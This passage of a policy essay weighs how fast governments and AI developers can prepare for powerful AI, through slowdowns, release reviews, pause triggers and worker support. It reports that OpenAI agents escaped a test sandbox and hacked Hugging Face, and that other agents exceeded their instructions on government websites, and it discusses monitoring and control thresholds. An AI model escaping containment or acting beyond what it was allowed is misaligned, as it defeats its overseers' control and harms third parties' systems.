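| Broad law at the EU's speed, 5 years | 87 | 60 | −20 to −8 | −12 | +16 |
| Broad law at the EU's speed, 20 years | 87 | 240 | +160 to +172 | +168 | +196 |
| Drug for a disease made with AI | 90 | 0 | −83 to −71 | −75 | −47 |
| Clearing the open-source backlog | No end in sight | 0 | Negative | Negative | Negative |

A new law as broad as the EU's would come too late for the two earlier dates unless AI took more than five years to spread. Retraining would be in time for every date if AI took five years to spread, but too late for the two earlier dates if it took one year.

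For broad laws and retraining, as for office work, the result usually depends mostly on the diffusion time. Moving the date from March 2028 to the middle of 2030 adds 28 months to the margin, while assuming that AI spreads in five years rather than one adds 48. With Narayanan's figure of 20 years, a broad law would have a positive margin of more than a decade. For hacking and biological attacks, the diffusion time is close to zero and only the lead time and the speed of the response matter, so the developers' dates deserve the most attention in preparing for these attacks.

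Starting early helps a great deal. The EU began in 2021, so its law will take full effect in only 20 months. Even if AI spread in one year, the margin for March 2028 would be +7 months instead of −60. But the law may be ready in time and still be unsuitable, because the EU drafted most of it before AI agents were useful.

The retraining rows have workers start retraining in December 2026, which is probably too optimistic. Few people will retrain while they still have a job, especially if they can't tell which jobs will remain after AI. Someone who starts after losing a job has a margin of −36 months in every column.

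### Emergency responses

Governments can act much faster in a crisis. In March 2020, Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. That December, British regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. If a treatment for a disease made with AI took 11 months, its margin for March 2028 would be +4 months instead of −75.

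Vaccine developers, however, could draw on years of earlier research, and governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Everyone could also see the danger. An emergency shortens the second and third steps of the cycle but does not make the first step happen sooner, because people usually treat something as an emergency only after it has caused harm.

Responses to AI can be quick too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations within two months of the launch, without waiting for any new law. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration, which had favoured leaving AI largely alone, reacted to Mythos with new policies. These responses came after a demonstration that was hard to dismiss and before any disaster, which is about the best case for acting quickly, but the backlog of repairs still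 grew.

Relying on emergency action is most dangerous when the damage is hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues warn that sudden mass unemployment could destabilize a society, and that this instability would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. A government can pay benefits within weeks, but rebuilding trust or restoring an industry takes longer.

### Whether AI can speed up adaptation

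AI may help institutions respond to the problems it causes. Evidence from software is encouraging when an organisation controls its own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own software and didn't have to go through volunteers.

Volunteers have benefited less. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner, introduced by Anthropic in October, that sends maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports. But VulnCheck objects that maintainers must still check whether each flaw is real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. If checking a bad report takes as long as fixing a real flaw, a tool that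 is wrong half the time doubles the work for each flaw fixed.

Attackers can use AI too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Maintainers would then have less time to release a fix before someone exploited the flaw, so they could fall behind even if they worked faster.

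In government, AI could draft rules, compare thousands of public comments or help write the technical standards that delayed the EU. It can't shorten a fixed consultation period or the time companies get to prepare. Suppose AI could do a third of the work on an 87-month law in 3 months instead of 29, and the other 58 months did not change. The law would then take 61 months, and its margin for March 2028 would rise from −12 months to +14 months if AI spread over five years.

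This assumes lawmakers start now, even if the AI isn't good enough until March 2028. They could spend the first 15 months on the slow parts and use AI for the rest later. If they did nothing until the AI arrived, the law would take 76 months from today.

### What can wait for better AI

Some people think most problems caused by superintelligence can wait, because a superintelligence that follows human intentions could solve them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research group Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree about some problems. For example, if AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, there is little point in spending heavily on searching for drugs without it. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, because AI will probably be able to help by the time it arrives.

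Other problems may arrive before AI can solve them. A leader could use moderately capable AI to take control of a country, and a superintelligence built later would then belong to that leader. AI could also damage public debate before anyone had AI good enough to repair it.

The chance to prevent a problem sometimes comes before the problem does. For example, the norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. Rivals may also find it easier to agree to share power before they know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them had won, it would no longer have a reason to share.

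Slow processes also need to begin early. AI might not speed up treaty negotiations much, and officials need years to learn enough to judge the advice AI gives them. Election schedules are also fixed. Members of the US House of Representatives elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2029, so they will be in office for both of the earlier dates in the table.

Even the plan to rely on AI later requires work now. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that civil servants in sensitive American and British jobs couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If purchasing rules take two years to change, a government could wait that long for models that companies and criminals already have.

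A critic could object that early preparation often goes to waste, as the Collingridge dilemma suggests. A detailed law about the jobs of 2035 would probably be wasted, but training officials, improving employment statistics and paying software maintainers would be useful under almost any timeline.

### When bottlenecks slow the disruption

Slow institutions can also protect people. Anthropic expects bottlenecks to determine how quickly most people's lives change, even if AI learns to improve itself. More intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Political resistance also causes delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such delays increase the margin by lengthening the lead time or the diffusion time.

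Some of this gain disappears when the same bottleneck slows the response. A hospital that needs five years to approve an AI system for diagnosis may need just as long to approve one that detects AI-generated medical fraud. If so, the two delays cancel out, and the margin is no larger than the lead time.

Bottlenecks also mostly slow people who follow the rules. Hospitals wait for approval and companies wait for legal review, but a criminal attacking a hospital's computers needs only a capable model and an unpatched flaw. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it warned that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread to people who might not use them safely.

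## Choosing ways to gain time

Bottlenecks give society unplanned extra time, but they do little to stop attackers. Governments and companies can also choose to gain time. They can slow frontier AI development, which lengthens the lead time; delay the release or wide use of new models, which lengthens the diffusion time; or prepare faster, which shortens the adaptation time.

The table gives an example of each, based on OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher, which was 15 months away in early December 2026.

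| Choice | Example | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the frontier | Developers work at half speed until they reach the target | 15 |
| Delay release | A 30-day safety review before launch | 1 |
| Speed up adaptation | AI does a third of the work on a law like the EU's | 26 |

With 15 extra months, a disclosure law passed at New York's speed would be ready eight months early instead of seven months late. A law as broad as the EU's would still be 45 months late, even with the extra time, if AI spread in a year. Some ways to gain time are also harder than others. Developers could start 30-day reviews next month, but nobody has ever made rival AI companies work at half speed.

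### Slowing the frontier

A developer can slow down by training its most capable models less often, with less computing power or with longer gaps for safety work. Few want to do so alone. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

In a statement published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", 1,224 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and Pachocki signed the statement, and both their companies endorsed it. According to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of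 Google DeepMind's.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the statement too soft. Some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and others at over 90%. Soares argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers disagreed that much about its safety. Mowshowitz would also have preferred a stronger statement, but thinks the mild wording allowed people who disagree about the danger to sign it.

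By September some signers wanted to slow down immediately. Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they agreed (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times, 2026). Amodei also warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). That would be March 2027, sooner than even California could pass and apply a new law.

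In December Altman said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand it. He was not very confident that a company could start full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong. The Newsweek journalist Tom Sanders reported that Altman wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it goes, though not necessarily for ever, because he expects people to get smarter too.

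Even if all these leaders want to slow down, each may have a reason to keep racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking a deal that would benefit both. Suppose two developers each value a joint slowdown at 3, both racing at 1, racing while the other slows at 4, and slowing alone at 0. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

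Inspections can change the result. Suppose a developer that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices, but only 1 if its rival finds out and starts racing again. If the chance of detection is *q*, cheating is worth

4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q

which is less than 3 if *q* is above one-third. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, but they have to improve as the prize grows. If racing alone were worth 10, the chance of detection would have to be above 78%.

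Anthropic expects training runs to be difficult to detect. They are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Countries have verified weapons agreements before, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but building the inspection systems and trust took decades.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a trial in which METR and three other organisations evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors like these could probably confirm that a known training run had stopped. They would have more trouble finding a secret one, and the Chinese government might not trust them.

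A deal between companies could also break competition law, as one of the OpenAI signers pointed out. In a statement posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind the American AI safety laws still asked developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The federal government has been less keen. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He cited the country's lead over China. Money is another obstacle. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

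Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than the companies. Their proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who try to evade the ban. It would halt other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

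The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. This is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the bill might have banned a model already in use.

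It's also unclear how long the pause would last. If Congress took years to set up the agency, the pause would last for years, whether or not the technology had become safer. A 2025 open letter with more than 50,000 signers, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, instead calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Those conditions fit the purpose better, but people could argue indefinitely about whether they had been met.

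### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence of what slowing down involves. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

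OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August the company still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and its new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, computing power for models of its class fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the fall.

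These percentages also show how little the total changed. If *A* is what Astra-class models had been using and *B* is what the others had been using, then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. The 15% of the fall that other models did not replace was therefore only about 2% of all the computing power in the comparison.

OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the chips that new controls free up. A rule that restricts one model mostly changes which models a company works on. To slow the company as a whole, a rule would need to limit total computing power for training or reserve the freed chips for safety research. But these figures cover one week at one company, and some of the other work may already have been safety research.

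Astra itself wasn't delayed for long. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later, 27 days after the first evidence.

OpenAI paused again in September, after finding that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In one case, the agents found public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again in future.

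OpenAI paused twice in three months, and in November its newest model still roughly tied the record on Epoch AI's index. This weakens the argument that no company can stop alone without falling behind. But neither pause lasted more than about two weeks, and many of the chips kept running, so a company that stopped completely for a year could do much worse.

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's first pause. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than a month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

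### Delaying release

Governments could keep a finished model off the market until it passes safety tests, rather than slow research. Amodei wants rules like those for aircraft. All models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would undergo independent testing for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed or withdraw one already on sale. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

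Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of its funding. The body would use test scores rather than computing power to decide which models to cover, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power would still be reviewed. Companies would share models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis says the body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

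A 30-day review is too short for people to retrain or legislatures to pass a law, but it could reveal a danger early or give defenders time to repair their software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The backlog of flaws in open-source software shows that early access isn't enough if nobody has time to fix them.

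The biggest weakness of these plans is that a model can be dangerous before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review before release would not have stopped them. Companies also use unreleased models for AI research. Strict release rules might encourage companies to keep their best models to themselves, which would leave the public with less warning of what was coming.

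One solution is to require approval before training continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used for nuclear power. OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as the nuclear industry's, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as they improve.

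Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how much time a delay can gain. If a company holds back a model with dangerous hacking skills for a year, but an open-weight model with the same skills appears after six months, the delay gains six months at most. Hassabis would test open models from any country, but refusing to approve one for the American market won't stop a criminal from downloading it.

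Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the programmer Simon Willison. It wants action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Such action could make open-weight models fall further behind, but they would still eventually reach any given level of ability.

Even a successful delay postpones a model's benefits. A model that can help criminals find security flaws can also help hospitals repair them, and everyone outside the early-access group has to wait for that help.

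### Speeding up adaptation

OpenAI has argued since 2023 for releasing AI gradually, so that people and governments can get used to each new ability before a stronger one arrives. Altman and Pachocki say that in an earlier phase, the company put systems into use and learned from how people used them. Real use can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss.

Gradual release works best when each release is a small step and the public models are close to the best internal ones. In November 2026, insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, so the public was getting used to less capable models than the companies already had. Releases also bring in money for training the next model, which can shorten the time that gradual release is meant to gain. In his December interview, Altman prioritized limits on self-improvement over letting everyone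 use new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research.

OpenAI's broader idea is "AI resilience", meaning all the organisations and systems that help society withstand AI's disruptions and recover quickly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from June 2026, calls for a resilience plan across the whole US government, a stronger federal centre for testing AI, and national rules that adopt the main points of the state safety laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes this last step as "reverse federalism". Resilience can include almost anything from software repairs to disaster planning, so a plan without budgets and deadlines could change very little.

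For workers, Amodei suggests several measures:

- **Wage insurance.** The government pays people part or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job.
- **Tax incentives.** Employers pay less tax if they avoid layoffs.
- **Training and job matching.** Workers get help to learn new skills and find employers who need them.
- **Long-term income support.** If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments provide a basic income or give everyone a share of invested wealth. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it.

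Wage insurance would be fairly cheap at first. Manning and Aguirre rated six million American workers as both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. If a tenth of them moved to jobs paying $20,000 a year less, covering the whole difference would cost $12 billion a year. But wage insurance does nothing for people who can't find any job, and that group would grow if AI became better than people at most work. Tax incentives can waste money by paying employers to keep staff they would have kept anyway.

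Amodei accepts that such policies are inefficient but expects AI's productivity gains to cover their cost. That expectation is reasonable if his forecast is right. If AI progress stalls, the gains will be smaller, but fewer people should need the money.

Better official statistics would help governments choose between these measures. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude, but it can't tell from that data who loses a job or what they earn next. Government tax and employment records could show this. The best American evidence on young workers came from a private payroll company. A similar national dataset that researchers could update every month would make it easier to separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy.

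### Warning about a race while running in it

Companies that warn of short timelines are also helping to shorten them. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Scientific American noted that sceptics could see Anthropic's June call for a way to pause AI as a strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company races towards it.

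The companies reply that stopping would leave the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic argues that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let "the least cautious actors" catch up. A developer at the frontier can also study dangerous abilities early, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and has more influence over the rules.

This reply is reasonable for any one company, but every company can use it. If they all see themselves as the careful one, they will all keep racing, each citing the others as the reason. The reply also doesn't justify going as fast as possible. A company that is three months ahead could spend two of those months on safety and still be ahead. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's revised safety policy commits it to matching its rivals' safety efforts, which is a much weaker promise if those efforts are poor.

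The argument about rivals is a stronger objection to one company stopping alone than to a joint slowdown. Since September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said they favour a slower pace. A good test of their sincerity is whether they accept inspections and limits on their total computing power.

### Planning when the dates may be wrong

A government can act without first deciding which timeline is right. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will arrive by mid-2028, and a measure costing $1 billion would prevent $4 billion of harm in that case. The measure's expected benefit is then $0.8 billion, which is less than its cost. But if it would also bring $0.5 billion in benefits in the other 80% of cases, where AI arrives ten years later, that adds $0.4 billion. The total of $1.2 billion makes the measure worth taking.

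Measures that would be useful even if AI advances slowly should come first. Expensive measures that make sense only if AI is about to become extremely capable can wait for a trigger, an event agreed in advance that would start them. Waiting is safe only if the trigger gives more warning than the measure takes to carry out. For example, if passing an income-support law takes 12 months and setting up the payments takes another three, the government needs 15 months' warning. It would need hardly any if it passed the law and set up the payment system now, but held off payments until the trigger.

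| Measure | If the dates are ten years early | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Better job statistics | Still useful for every other change in the economy | Now |
| Paying people to repair open-source software | Still useful, because the flaws already exist | Now |
| Independent tests of hacking ability | Still useful, because models already have it | Now |
| Research on verifying a slowdown | Cheap, and treaties take many years | Now |
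| Wage insurance | Costs little if few people lose pay | Pass now; spending rises with claims |
| Large-scale income support | Very expensive and possibly unnecessary | Prepare now; pay when employment falls sharply |
| Coordinated slowdown | Delays medicines and other benefits | Prepare now; start at an agreed danger level |

As Anthropic points out, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges. OpenAI's Critical threshold had a trigger, but the company was its own judge. Anthropic has a threshold for accelerated progress and, according to SmarterX, another for the cost of replacing its research staff with AI. Cotra's disagreement with Anthropic about accelerated progress shows that explicit thresholds don't prevent disputes.

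*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for linking pauses to safety tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts who agree on that principle could still disagree about whether any particular model is dangerous enough to justify a pause.

Pausing or slowing down by default can help when the evidence is unclear. If OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious type of alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A coordinated slowdown could use a similar rule with a longer deadline. Developers would have perhaps 60 days to convince an outside judge that they had not crossed the threshold, and the slowdown would start automatically if they failed.

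Employment figures would be a better trigger for income support than any measure of AI. In the American payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs has been falling by about 3% a year. Amodei's warning that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years implies a fall of about 13% a year or more. A government could start payments if the fall stayed above 8% for a year and stop them once it had stayed below 3% for two years. It would also need to compare exposed jobs with others, so that an ordinary recession didn't trigger the payments.

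There is also a case for saving a slowdown until it would do the most good. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks that pausing for a year at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. AI agents have since made the best safety researchers much faster, so six extra months now might determine the outcome. By that reasoning, the best time to slow down is just before AI can improve itself without people, when safety researchers have the best tools they can still control. Waiting is risky because METR's measurements detect an acceleration only after it has begun.
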